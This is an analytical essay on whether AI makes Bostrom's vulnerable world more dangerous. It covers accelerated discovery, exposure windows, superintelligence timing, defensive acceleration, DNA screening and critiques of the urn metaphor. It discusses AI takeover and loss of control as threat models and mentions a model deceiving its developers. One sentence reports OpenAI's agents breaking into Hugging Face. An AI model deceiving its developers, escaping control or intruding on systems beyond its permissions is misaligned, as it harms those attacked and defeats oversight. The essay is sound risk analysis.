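AI could increase the number of discoveries people make each year, lead to discoveries that humans would never have made, and reduce the skill needed to use a discovery. These effects can occur separately, and they create different dangers.

Clarke and Whittlestone describe several ways in which AI could speed up discovery. It could make scientists more productive, free other workers to become scientists, and generate wealth to pay for research. They expect the most dramatic change if AI systems do the research themselves, since software can run many experiments at once and at all hours. However, a faster pace alone would only change when humanity draws a black ball. With a tenfold acceleration, a black ball that is 300 years of research away would be drawn in 30 years. The vulnerable world hypothesis is about what happens "at some point", so a faster pace does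 not make it more likely to be true.

Discoveries that were out of human reach add to the set of balls that humanity can draw. Clarke and Whittlestone give the example of protein folding, the problem of working out a protein's shape. Biologists had struggled with it for years because there were too many possibilities to search, until the AI system AlphaFold 2 made a breakthrough. Nielsen wonders whether there is a very simple way to end humanity that people are not intelligent enough to find but a superintelligence could. If there is, AI could endanger a civilisation that would otherwise have been safe indefinitely. It is hard to say how common such cases would be, because nobody can show that humans would never have solved a problem, given enough centuries.

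AI could also make existing knowledge easier to use, which requires no new discovery. Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, including trained scientists, and bought a sheep station in Australia to look for uranium. But its chemical and biological attacks killed only dozens of people. Nielsen worries that AI would increase "the supply of apocalyptic competence".

If one in a thousand of an apocalyptic residual of 8,000 people had the skill to carry out a devastating attack, there would be eight capable attackers. If AI raised the proportion to one in ten, there would be 800, even if nobody became more malicious. The number of attackers needed to cause devastation might lie anywhere in a range of three to six orders of magnitude, and a hundredfold increase covers two of them. It would therefore make the difference between safety and devastation in between a third and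 two-thirds of cases, compared with 5 or 10 per cent for halving the residual. The proportions are invented, but the calculation suggests that changes in ability could matter far more than any likely change in motive.

### What speed changes

A faster pace of discovery is dangerous only if something important doesn't speed up with it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) call this mismatch "asymmetric acceleration". People would still think, learn and negotiate at their usual speed, and institutions would keep the same schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold acceleration of technology to living through the last century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

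Suppose scientists first learn that a technology may be dangerous after 10 years of research, and someone can build it after 30. Preparing for it takes 15 calendar years, however fast research goes, because people must negotiate treaties, pass laws and construct buildings. At ordinary speed, the preparations begin in year 10 and finish in year 25, five years before the technology can be built. If research goes ten times faster, the warning comes in year 1 and the technology can be built in year 3, but the preparations still take until year 16, leaving the world exposed for 13 years.

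Now suppose that preparation is useless, and that protection depends on a discovery that takes 20 more years of research after the danger appears. At the ordinary pace of research, the world is exposed for 20 years. If research is ten times faster, it is exposed for only two, so in this case faster research helps a great deal.

| Speed of research | Exposure if protection takes 15 calendar years | Exposure if protection takes 20 more years of research |
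|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None (ready 5 years early) | 20 years |
| Twofold | 5 years | 10 years |
| Tenfold | 13 years | 2 years |

If research goes *k* times as fast as usual, exposure in the first case is 15 − 20/*k* years, or zero if that is negative. The margin of safety disappears once research is a third faster than usual, so even a moderate acceleration can cause trouble. If the chance of catastrophe were 5 per cent in each year of exposure, the total chance would be about 49 per cent over 13 years and about 10 per cent over two.

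Most real protection presumably needs both research and calendar time. Someone has to invent a vaccine, for example, then test it, manufacture it and persuade people to take it. If protection takes 20 years of research followed by five years of calendar time, making research ten times faster cuts exposure from 25 years to seven. Speeding up research further could save at most two more years, because the other five are calendar time.

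Warning matters as well as speed. If an AI system found a recipe for ruin that nobody had expected, the warning would arrive at the same time as the danger, and the world would be exposed for the full 15 years even at ordinary speed. Experts can also fail to recognise a warning. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, a self-described expert in explosives, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

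Several dangers in quick succession would be even worse. Suppose a new one appears after every 20 years' worth of research, each with the same warning as the first, and governments can prepare for only one at a time. At the ordinary pace of research, they finish preparing for each danger before the next warning. At ten times that pace, the fourth danger arrives in year 9, when they are still preparing for the first, and they are not ready for it until year 61.

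The figure of 15 years is made up but not unrealistic. *ARCHES* cites the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as a success for international coordination. Governments agreed to it in 1987, "only" 14 years after scientists discovered the problem. If research moved ten times faster, 14 years would contain 140 years' worth of research.

Some delays would be easier to remove. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which must announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead. The meeting on Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results. A government that took the danger seriously could presumably shorten the notice period. It is less clear that anyone could speed up the judgement of frightened people. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours at ten times the speed,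 and Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier than the actual one.

Nielsen thinks the best objection to his argument is that humanity usually allows innovation and deals with problems as they arise, and that this has worked for thousands of technologies. A sceptic could add that people in 5000 BCE would have predicted disaster if told that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power. Instead, societies developed the rule of law, democracy and other ways for people to restrain one another. Nielsen accepts that better institutions helped a great deal, but they took about seven thousand years to develop, and he does not think anyone should assume they will improve fast enough again.

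### One challenge among several

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that, soon after AI matches human researchers, it will more likely than not produce a century's worth of technological progress within a decade. They expect this progress to create a series of "grand challenges". They count a development as a grand challenge if decisions about how to handle it change the expected value of the future by at least a thousandth of the difference in value between immediate, painless human extinction and a civilisation in which everyone is perfectly moral and cooperates to produce the best outcome.

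Highly destructive technologies are one such challenge, along with AI takeover, extreme concentration of power and the treatment of digital minds. The list also includes "unknown unknowns", since someone in 1925 trying hard to predict the next hundred years would have missed most of what mattered. So MacAskill and Moorhouse agree with Nielsen that alignment would leave serious problems unsolved, but they do not treat dangerous discoveries as the one underlying problem.

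Some of the dangers they describe do not depend on discovery. Robots that build more robots could let industry grow extremely quickly, and countries could then accumulate far more nuclear weapons of kinds that already exist. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a catastrophic nuclear winter is unlikely with today's arsenals but would be much more likely if they were orders of magnitude larger. Clean energy could also do great harm at a large enough scale. If fusion reactors produced half as much power as the sunlight reaching the Earth, the waste heat would warm the planet by about 25°C. That would be a Type-2b vulnerability, like Bostrom's "worse global warming", but without greenhouse gases.

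They expect all this to significantly raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe for many years, but they do not claim that rapid progress would be worse overall than slow progress.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think some problems can be left for an aligned superintelligence to solve. There is not much point in searching by hand for new drugs, for example, if AI will soon do it far better. But waiting fails when the danger arrives before the help does, which they suggest could be true of highly destructive technologies. It also fails when preparation must start early, as with a treaty that takes years to negotiate. The most dangerous period may therefore be one in which AI is good enough to find new weapons but not yet good enough, or not yet trusted enough, to protect people from them.

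### Whether control is a secondary question

Nielsen thinks writers on AI have concentrated too much on systems that escape human control. Readers who find such an escape implausible tend to conclude that AI poses no existential risk, even though a human with the same power could be just as dangerous. He does not deny that a system might escape control, but he argues that this is not the fundamental issue.

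The problem of controlling AI may be more fundamental than Nielsen allows. AI systems that already ran much of the world's machinery and infrastructure could deprive people of what they need to live without discovering anything new. Nielsen can fit this into his argument because he counts an AI takeover as one instance of the vulnerable world hypothesis, but keeping recipes for ruin away from doomsday cults would not prevent one. People should not build a superintelligence they cannot control. If they can control it, it might be enough for governments to agree on who builds it and how people use it.

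Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection, which Nielsen discusses in his postscript. If one superintelligence came to dominate the world, an outcome called a "singleton", safeguards on that system would be enough because no other systems could evade them, and alignment would be the goal. Nielsen replies that alignment would still be only a means to safety, and one that companies already have good reason to pay for. This does not seem to answer the objection fully, because his argument depends on there being many systems with different owners, which would not be the case with a singleton.

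Another reply is that an aligned system could foresee dangerous research and refuse to do it. Developers could give it a rule against creating technologies that human institutions cannot handle, and it would presumably recognise such technologies better than people do. People have sometimes recognised such dangers early. Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction five years before anyone discovered fission, and biologists have warned about mirror bacteria, which no one has yet made.

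This would work if there were only one superintelligence, or if every developer adopted the rule. Otherwise, another developer's system would do the research, and its owners would get any benefits. The rule would also be difficult to write. In 1925 quantum mechanics was a theory about atoms with no apparent connection to bombs, so a system that refused any research that might one day prove dangerous would have to refuse most basic science. A system that refused only to help with the last steps towards a weapon would be much more useful, but it might already have supplied most of the knowledge needed to build one. Still, the reply shows that alignment can mean more than obedience, and Nielsen's argument is most convincing when applied to systems that do whatever their owners want.

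People who disagree with Nielsen about control may still agree with him about what to do. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) regard loss of control as the default outcome of building superintelligence soon, and list misuse as a separate risk. They want governments to gain the ability to halt dangerous AI development, and argue that this ability would be valuable even to people not worried about alignment, because it would also help against terrorism and conflict between states. Nielsen also lists a pause or slowdown among the kinds of work he would like to see more of.

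### Whether alignment research hastens the danger

Nielsen's most controversial claim is that much alignment research makes catastrophe more likely. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind of answers people prefer. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of AI safety research, began developing it in the mid-2010s. Earlier chatbots were often offensive. Users could easily get Microsoft's Tay, for example, to say terrible things. The technique made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass market, and ChatGPT's success helped start a very well-funded race towards superintelligence. Nielsen compares such methods to the mechanisms that control when a nuclear bomb explodes, because nobody would build bombs that went off at random.

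In 2023 he called this a dilemma and said he was torn. If researchers avoid practical work on alignment, humanity may have no chance of building safe systems, but if they pursue it, they may hasten a disaster that their work cannot prevent. By 2025 he had largely made up his mind. Companies will pay for safety that makes their products more attractive, so Nielsen thinks people should work on the kinds the market does not supply, such as governance and defences outside the AI companies. He believes that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely, though he says he has never hoped so desperately to be wrong.

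The history of ChatGPT supports the weaker claim that human feedback made chatbots more useful and so attracted money to AI. Nielsen does not estimate how much sooner superintelligence will arrive as a result. With so much profit available, somebody else might fairly soon have found another way to make chatbots presentable.

Nielsen's case also contains a tension. If companies would pay for alignment work anyway, one more researcher adds little to safety but also does little to speed up AI. If alignment researchers' work has made enough difference to do serious harm, it might also have made a real difference to safety. Nielsen suspects that alignment work has brought a singleton closer in time but made it less likely to happen at all, and he calls the issue genuinely complicated.

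Alignment research also varies widely in its effects. Training a chatbot to be polite makes it easier to sell, while a test showing that a model had deceived its developers might persuade a company to delay a release.

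## The view that AI is the best protection, and whether defence can keep pace

An AI system that can find new weapons can presumably find defences too, so some people think a world without advanced AI would be more dangerous than one with it. They disagree about what the protection would look like. Some hope for a safe superintelligence powerful enough to manage every dangerous technology that came after it. Others want to distribute many defensive tools widely, partly because they would not trust anyone with that much power.

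### Getting the order right

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued for building superintelligence long before he wrote about black balls. He compared it with advanced nanotechnology, which he feared people would use in war or terrorism. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both nanotechnology and, later, superintelligence. If a safe superintelligence comes first, it can protect people from nanotechnology, so humanity faces only one of the two risks. Bostrom thought people would probably build superintelligence eventually anyway, and concluded that they should do so as soon as possible, though "with great care".

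*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) examines this argument using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord gave AI a 10 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, assuming that people put serious effort into preventing one. His figures for engineered pandemics and other future technologies come to about 8 per cent. If humanity faced those technologies first and then AI, its chance of surviving both would be about 83 per cent (0.92 × 0.9). If AI came first and then removed the other risks, the chance would be 90 per cent, about seven percentage points higher.

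This assumes that AI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives, which seems unlikely, because hurrying leaves less time to work out how to make it safe. McAleese borrows a distinction from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk, such as nuclear war or an asteroid strike, builds up for as long as the world remains vulnerable to it. A step risk comes from a single transition, such as the creation of the first superintelligence, and may shrink if people have longer to prepare.

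McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers this by about one percentage point. The state risks in Ord's figures add only about 0.003 per cent a year, so if they were the only other danger, humanity could wait a thousand years without much risk building up. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group discussion of Bostrom's book, includes an objection from Kenzi Amodei to the idea that the present is this safe. The objection is based on the "Great Filter", which is whatever prevents civilisations from spreading visibly through space.

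The other dangerous technologies are a better reason to hurry. McAleese says that speeding up would make sense if each year without superintelligence added more than about 1 per cent to the other risks, but his own assumptions imply a threshold of about 2 per cent, because a one-year delay raises the chance of surviving AI from 50 to 51 per cent, a relative gain of 2 per cent. An 8 per cent risk spread evenly over a century is less than 0.1 per cent a year. Hurrying would be the better choice only if nearly all of that risk fell within about four years, or if alignment research were making hardly any progress.

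How much each risk changes in a year matters more than the totals, though McAleese emphasises that the 8 per cent for other technologies is close to the 10 per cent for AI. On these guesses, delay is clearly better.

The guesses could be badly wrong. The other risks may also vary over time. If AI speeds up discovery as much as Nielsen fears, they would be greatest in the years just before superintelligence, which would be a bad time to pause. McAleese also worries about a "hardware overhang". If chips keep improving while developers wait, more organisations will be able to afford to build a superintelligence, and some of them may have no safety team.

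### The cost of waiting

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives a different reason not to wait long. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom compares building one to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

Bostrom asks what would be best for people already alive, who have about 40 years left on average. He assumes superintelligent medicine would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that AI kills everybody, launching it immediately increases life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below 97 per cent. If medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

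When he assumes that AI becomes safer over time, he finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. An early launch is favoured both when safety research is very fast, because the risk soon falls, and when it is very slow, because waiting reduces the risk very little. In many of his scenarios, developers should reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely, since they can learn most about a system's safety once they have it. He would keep this pause fairly short, partly because AI that is nearly good enough might already be spreading the ability to make bioweapons.

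Most of this has little to do with black balls. Someone with 40 years left has a yearly risk of death of about 2.5 per cent, nearly all of it from ageing and disease. That is more than 25 times the yearly risk that Ord's figures imply for other dangerous technologies. The 97 per cent therefore mainly measures how much risk people might accept to avoid growing old. It isn't evidence that superintelligence would be good at protecting civilisation, and it excludes future generations. In a forum post introducing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had also planned to analyse which timing would minimise existential risk, but left this for future work that he might never do.

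It is also unclear how the superintelligence would protect people. McAleese reasons that an aligned superintelligence could eliminate all remaining risks because it would be powerful enough, but this does not follow if some dangers have no defence. An AI could prevent those only by stopping people from creating them, which would mean watching everyone or controlling research. The AI would then be carrying out the extreme policing and global governance that Bostrom lists as ways to stabilise the world. If there were several superintelligences with different owners, perhaps none of them could do this.

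### Many defenders instead of one

People could also change the order of inventions without rushing AI, by slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that make people safer, so that the protection arrives first. This is called "differential technological development", a term Nielsen (2024) traces to a 2002 paper by Bostrom.

Bostrom thinks this makes sense even if people will eventually develop every possible technology, because they can still influence which comes first. If a defence cannot arrive before the weapon, it helps to shorten the gap. He admits that the idea does not fit the original urn, in which nobody knows the colour of a ball before drawing it. So he suggests giving the balls textures that hint at their colours, and tying some together with elastic bands so that pulling one out drags others along. The inventions he would speed up include better ways to monitor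 disease outbreaks and detect secret weapons programmes.

General progress in AI is hard to fit into differential development, because it can speed up many other technologies, whether beneficial, harmful or mixed. A more capable model may be better at designing both vaccines and pathogens. Differential development therefore has to focus mostly on how people use AI.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, promotes a version of the idea called d/acc. According to Big Think, the name stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration" and plays on e/acc, or effective accelerationism, an online movement whose overriding goal is faster technology. In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin says he is enthusiastic about technology in general but fears that superintelligent AI built in the wrong way could bring doom or permanently disempower humanity.

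Unlike the plan for a guardian superintelligence, d/acc emphasises decentralisation. Air filters, vaccines and secure software protect people without anyone having to decide who is dangerous, and they keep working if a government or company turns out to be untrustworthy. But Buterin does not think defensive technology is enough. According to Bitcoinist, a cryptocurrency news site, he also wants strong liability rules and regulation, because he thinks superintelligence could arrive in as little as five years and that "we can't just accelerate the good".

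Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, apply the principle within AI, by asking which uses of it people should speed up. They suggest:

- Tools that help people understand what is happening, such as forecasting systems and reliable fact-checkers.
- Tools that help people cooperate, such as automated negotiation, which might let AI companies or governments find an agreement they all prefer to racing.
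- Tools aimed at a particular danger, such as systems that automate alignment research.

Better models will eventually make many of these tools possible, but people can get them sooner by preparing the data in advance, so that a tool is ready as soon as the underlying models are good enough. They can also build the surrounding software, find willing users, or persuade whoever controls the computing power to devote some to these uses early. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt point out that one group can often take such steps alone, whereas delaying a dangerous capability may require rivals to agree.

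They also argue that a small speed-up can matter a great deal if it makes a remedy arrive before the danger instead of after it. Suppose a dangerous capability is due six months before the defence against it. Bringing the defence forward by seven months would remove the exposure. If the gap were five years, the same seven months would remove less than an eighth of it. The argument is therefore strongest where the gap is already short.

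Some of the tools could also do harm. Software that helps governments negotiate might help criminals cooperate, and a system that can automate alignment research can probably automate other AI research. If both kinds of research speed up equally, developers reach the dangerous systems sooner, with no more alignment research done than if neither had sped up.

Funding is another difficulty. The Institute for Progress (IFP) complains that too few projects use AI to build technologies that help defenders more than attackers. This is not very surprising, since developers cannot charge everyone who avoids a disease because of their work. Nielsen describes the broader task as aligning the values and institutions of a liberal society, including the market, with differential technological development.

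### When more investment helps the defender

All these plans depend on the offence-defence balance, which is how hard it is to do harm with a technology compared with preventing or absorbing that harm. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019) argue that the balance for a given technology can change as both sides invest more. In their models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, growing investment favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

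Suppose two countries share a long border and each has only a few soldiers. The defender cannot guard the whole border, so the attacker can walk through a gap. If both armies grow, the defender eventually has enough soldiers to leave no gaps.

Something similar can happen with software. Imagine a program with 100 flaws, in which attackers and defenders each find the same share, *p*, independently of one another. Defenders repair everything they find. Attackers can use a flaw only if they find it and the defenders do not, so on average they have 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*) usable flaws:

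| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws, on average | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | Almost 100% |
| 50% | 25 | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 9 | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

Beyond 50 per cent, further investment by both sides reduces the number of usable flaws. An attacker may need only one, though, so the program does not become reasonably safe until both sides can find nearly all the flaws. AI could make that possible by searching for flaws far more cheaply than people can. But it could first make things worse for anyone whose software starts near the top of the table.

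The calculation also assumes that every user installs every repair. If both sides find 99 per cent of the flaws but a user installs only 90 per cent of the repairs, attackers have about 11 usable flaws on that user's computers instead of one. Getting people to update their software then matters much more than finding the last few flaws. In real life, unlike in the model, attackers and defenders with similar tools will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defenders, but programmers also keep writing new ones.

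### Finding and repairing flaws in software

AI tools were finding many software vulnerabilities by September 2026, and there are signs that this was helping defenders more than attackers. The model gives some reason to expect the number of discoveries to rise for a while and then fall, as the tools run out of flaws to find. Nobody knows how high it will go or how long the fall will take.

AI is also good at working out what flaw an update repairs, so once a company publishes the update, attackers can quickly learn how to attack anyone who has not installed it. Putting off updates until a convenient time is therefore much riskier than it used to be.

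This is one reason for developers to give their strongest models to defenders first. Suppose attackers and defenders can each find half of the 100 flaws, which leaves 25 that attackers can use. If a new model lets defenders find 90 while attackers still find 50, only five remain usable. The number rises to nine when attackers get the same model. That is still far fewer than 25, but it is the same number as if both sides had received the model together and defenders had made their repairs at once. The head start therefore mainly protects people while repairs are under way.

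It also protects only the organisations that receive the model or use software from those that do. A water company running an old, unmaintained program gets no protection. Technical expertise does not guarantee safety either, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which is an AI company.

### A repair to DNA screening

Defenders have had a comparable success in biology. Companies that make DNA to order can use software to check orders for dangerous sequences, largely by looking for similarities to known ones. But AI tools for designing proteins can produce versions that look unfamiliar and might still work the same way.

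In *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening against Generative Protein Design Tools*, published in *Science*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used AI to generate tens of thousands of variants of 72 proteins of concern and ran them through four screening tools. They worked only on computers. The tools did not detect the variants reliably, so the researchers worked with the tools' developers on patches. The patched tools detected on average about 97 per cent of the variants that seemed most likely to keep their original function.

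This is encouraging, because the researchers found the weakness by looking for it rather than by investigating an attack, and the developers could fix it without new drugs or public cooperation. Still, nobody made the proteins in the study, so some of the variants that the tools missed might not have worked. Proteins such as toxins also do not spread from person to person, so the study is only indirect evidence about defence against pandemics. Catching 97 per cent of attempts would be excellent for ordinary fraud, but it is less reassuring when one success might kill a great many people. The patches also do not affect orders placed with companies that do not screen, and companies can choose not to screen where the law does not require it.

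### What people cannot patch

Although the proteins were biological, the developers were repairing software, so they could copy the repair to every company that used it. Nobody could have updated people's immune systems that way if somebody had already released a dangerous pathogen.

The main reason to doubt that success in cyber security will carry over to other dangers is that other defences can take longer to put in place. Software companies can sometimes fix a flaw in days, but a new vaccine still needs trials and factories, however quickly AI does the research. Bostrom makes much the same point about medicine in general when he doubts that AI would quickly reduce death rates before superintelligence arrives.

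A supporter of d/acc could reply that some defences work without anyone knowing what the threat will be. Cleaner indoor air and good masks should help against many airborne diseases, including ones that do not exist yet. Governments could do the slow work of installing air-cleaning equipment and stockpiling masks years in advance. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest preparing now for a time when skilled analysis is cheap, for instance by designing contact-tracing apps that could give each user detailed advice about exposure to a disease.

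This seems a good answer to familiar types of danger. It is weaker against dangers nobody has imagined, and it depends on people paying for protection before they are frightened.

Institutions may be even harder to speed up than factories. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt hope that AI forecasters could help rival parties agree on what to expect, if the forecasters had strong track records and the parties trusted them. But it takes at least five years to build a track record on five-year forecasts. Automated negotiators might draft a treaty within hours, but governments would still have to decide whether to trust each other.

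Some dangers might remain even with plenty of time to prepare defences. Nielsen (2024) notes in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that whether something is a recipe for ruin depends partly on what else exists when people discover it. A pathogen that would devastate one population may do little to another that is already immune, and long-range missiles are less of a threat if an effective shield already exists. This is a good argument for differential development. But Nielsen thinks there may be "dominant" recipes for ruin, which would be extremely difficult to defend against no matter what people had built beforehand. He considers some kind of self-replicating technology a plausible example, and sees little protection against it except preventing its development.

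Bostrom likewise says that differential development is not enough on its own if destruction keeps its advantage over defence even when technology is fully developed. It could still delay the danger, but society would eventually have to prevent anyone from using the destructive technology, and AI would help mainly by making surveillance easier.

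## The view that the urn picture misleads

Several critics think the harm a technology does depends on what else people have built, how they use it and who governs them, whereas Bostrom's urn makes danger look like a fixed property of a single invention. Some of their objections could be met with a better metaphor, but others, if correct, also weaken the argument that AI would endanger civilisation by speeding up discovery.

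### Balls that change colour

In his Effective Altruism Forum essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Maxwell Tabarrok (2022) argues that an invention's colour depends on what people have drawn before it. An easily made pathogen would be much less dangerous to people who already had cheap vaccines, good protective equipment or genetically improved immune systems. Rich societies can also afford more safety. Tabarrok assumes that every dangerous technology has at least one antidote, and concludes that people should draw from the urn widely and quickly.

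Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, including one black ball and its antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the black ball comes out before the antidote half the time. If they draw ten at a time, the two sometimes come out together, and the black ball comes first about 45 per cent of the time. Drawing more balls at a time therefore helps only a little unless each handful contains a large share of the urn. If there are many black balls, at least one is likely to come out before its antidote, even if every black ball has one. With ten such pairs and single draws, the chance that every antidote comes out before its black ball is 1 in 1,024.

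The argument's stronger point is about speed. Civilisation might survive for a while after drawing a black ball, and faster research would shorten the wait for an antidote. But even drawing the black ball and its antidote together is not enough, because faster research does not shorten the parts of protection that take calendar time, such as getting a vaccine from the laboratory to the people who need it.

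Bostrom had already conceded that the colours can change, since he describes vulnerabilities as opening and closing. Besides the textures and elastic bands, he suggests the urn must be tubular, because some inventions have to come before others, and no society is likely to have both jet planes and flint axes. He also replaces the single hand with a crowd of prospectors reaching in for "gold and glory, and citations".

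The number of researchers matters because restraint by most of them may achieve little. If 20 groups could publish a dangerous result, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one publishes is 64 per cent. Bostrom calls a version of this the "unilateralist's curse". When many well-meaning people can each act alone, one person's misjudgement is enough for a very unwise act to go ahead.

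The objection that a technology has no fixed colour therefore weakens the metaphor more than the hypothesis, whose exact wording refers to "a set of capabilities" rather than balls. Nor does it refute the accelerator argument, because AI would add a great many hands drawing from the urn, and the outcome would still depend on whether the antidotes arrive in time. Tabarrok's conclusion depends heavily on every danger having an antidote, which Nielsen denies when he suggests that some recipes for ruin may be "dominant".

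Tabarrok also doubts that governments can make good use of the textures. A regulator who cannot tell the balls apart will hold back antidotes along with dangers, and even an accurate rule may restrain the wrong people. Bostrom would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, which could make bombs easier to build. Tabarrok replies that a ban would stop companies such as GE and Hitachi, which want fuel for power stations, but not North Korea or Iran. This is a fair warning, but companies that develop a method also make it easier for others to copy.

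### Danger from governments

Tabarrok's other main argument is that powerful states have been more dangerous than free invention. Many of the deadliest events in history were massacres and famines that governments inflicted on their own people. None killed 15 per cent of humanity, but he thinks they are the closest anyone has come. A world government with the powers Bostrom describes could do the same on a larger scale, with no other state to stop it. It would also have reasons to seek new weapons to protect its position, and to suppress inventions that might strengthen its opponents, including some antidotes.

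Tabarrok also does not think that governments solve problems merely because they can. Many could already stop subsidising fossil fuels and wasteful farming, but they continue because the subsidies benefit small groups with political influence.

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) makes the related complaint that Bostrom says almost nothing about the downsides of stronger governance, on the grounds that people already know them. Hanson thinks anyone looking for new reasons to want more governance should look just as hard for new reasons to want less. He also cites the legal maxim that "bad cases make bad law", because it may be very hard to weigh unlikely disasters caused by weak governments against unlikely disasters caused by strong ones.

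Bostrom says that the hypothesis gives one reason for stronger policing and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He does not recommend a world government all things considered. Nobody has reliable figures for weighing such an authority, but suppose there is a one in five chance that the world is heading for near-certain devastation, and that a world authority would prevent half of such disasters. The authority would then lower the chance of devastation by ten percentage points, so on this count alone it would be worth having only if its own chance of causing something equally bad was below 10 per cent.

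These are objections to a remedy, so the urn could still contain black balls and AI could still find them. But the objections suggest that people should worry at least as much about what AI could give governments as about what it could give lone attackers.

### Collapse without a black ball

Civilisation might collapse even if every invention were harmless by itself. *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (David Manheim, 2020) replaces the urn with a robot that explores a dangerous landscape in search of rewards. The robot might walk into a trap, which is the danger Bostrom describes, but it might also dig so much that the ground gives way. Manheim hypothesises that if technological development continues indefinitely, societies will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

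He starts with a simple model. If a system needs all of its parts, and each part *i* fails independently with probability *F*ᵢ, the system fails with probability 1 − (1 − *F*₁)(1 − *F*₂)…(1 − *F*ₙ). A traditional farm needed a family, a blacksmith and some draught animals. A modern one may also need satellites, specialised chips, remote servers and software for ordering supplies. If each part has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, the results are:

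| Parts that must all work | Chance of failure | Chance if every part has an independent backup |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 10% |

Backups are extremely effective in this model, but only because they fail independently. Carmakers that had tried to protect their supply chains discovered in 2011 that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from one factory, which the tsunami in Japan had shut down. Microsoft Windows and Linux are so widely used that a single flaw in either can affect organisations in every industry.

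A failure would have to meet three conditions to bring down civilisation:

- People cannot return to simpler methods, for example because they have scrapped the old equipment and the workers who understood it have retired.
- Failures are rare enough that people build far beyond what they can maintain or replace before anything goes wrong.
- Failures spread from one system to another, or many systems fail at once.

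Manheim thinks all three are plausible. He also argues that companies will spend too little on prevention, because a company can lose only what it has, even if its failure would do much more damage to everyone else. The money it does spend may prevent the small failures that would have warned people about the large ones.

Manheim presents this as a fifth kind of vulnerability, but his account of the incentives makes it look very much like Type-2b, with fragility in place of pollution. Either way, he is right that Bostrom's exact hypothesis could still be true even if no single technology is a black ball. Better policing and gentler motives would not help, because the people causing the danger are only trying to run efficient businesses. Slower development, global governance, and research into technologies that keep working when something else fails might help.

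The hypothesis is far from proven. Computer networks are very complex but also resilient, because engineers designed them to be. Manheim accepts that his argument would fail if people could find weak points easily enough, which AI might make possible. But AI could also create a new weak point if thousands of companies relied on the same few models. This objection to the urn picture strengthens the case for worrying about acceleration, because rapid innovation could be dangerous even if AI never helped anyone discover a weapon.

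### Slow adoption and resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will change the world so quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful applications and adopting those applications, each of which happens at its own speed. Where mistakes could be dangerous, they think adoption lags decades behind what the technology can do, because organisations and regulations change slowly.

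If critics are right that new technologies are adopted slowly, the accelerator argument is much weaker. A discovery harms nobody until someone builds and uses it, and slow adoption gives everyone else time to respond.

However, some of the things that slow adoption do not slow attackers. A terrorist does not need the evidence, approval and insurance that a hospital needs before it lets an AI system treat patients. Attackers do face practical obstacles, in laboratories and elsewhere. But a sufficiently destructive weapon does not have to be widely adopted, since one use may be enough. Slow adoption is more reassuring about Type-2b dangers such as gradual disempowerment, which depend on very large numbers of people and firms using AI.

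Narayanan and Kapoor also say they are describing the median outcome and have not tried to quantify probabilities. A forecast of what will most likely happen over the next few decades can be correct without ruling out a disaster that is unlikely in that period or comes after it. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, adds that a gradual start would not show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

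Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience, so that society can withstand AI-related harm from any source. They argue that drastic measures based on fear of an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse. According to Austin ML Journal Club's summary (2025), they think stopping AI from spreading is infeasible and probably counterproductive. The summary divides their proposals into protecting democratic institutions, building the technical and policy skills that defences require, taking steps that would help however AI develops, and taking steps that assume people stay in control of it.

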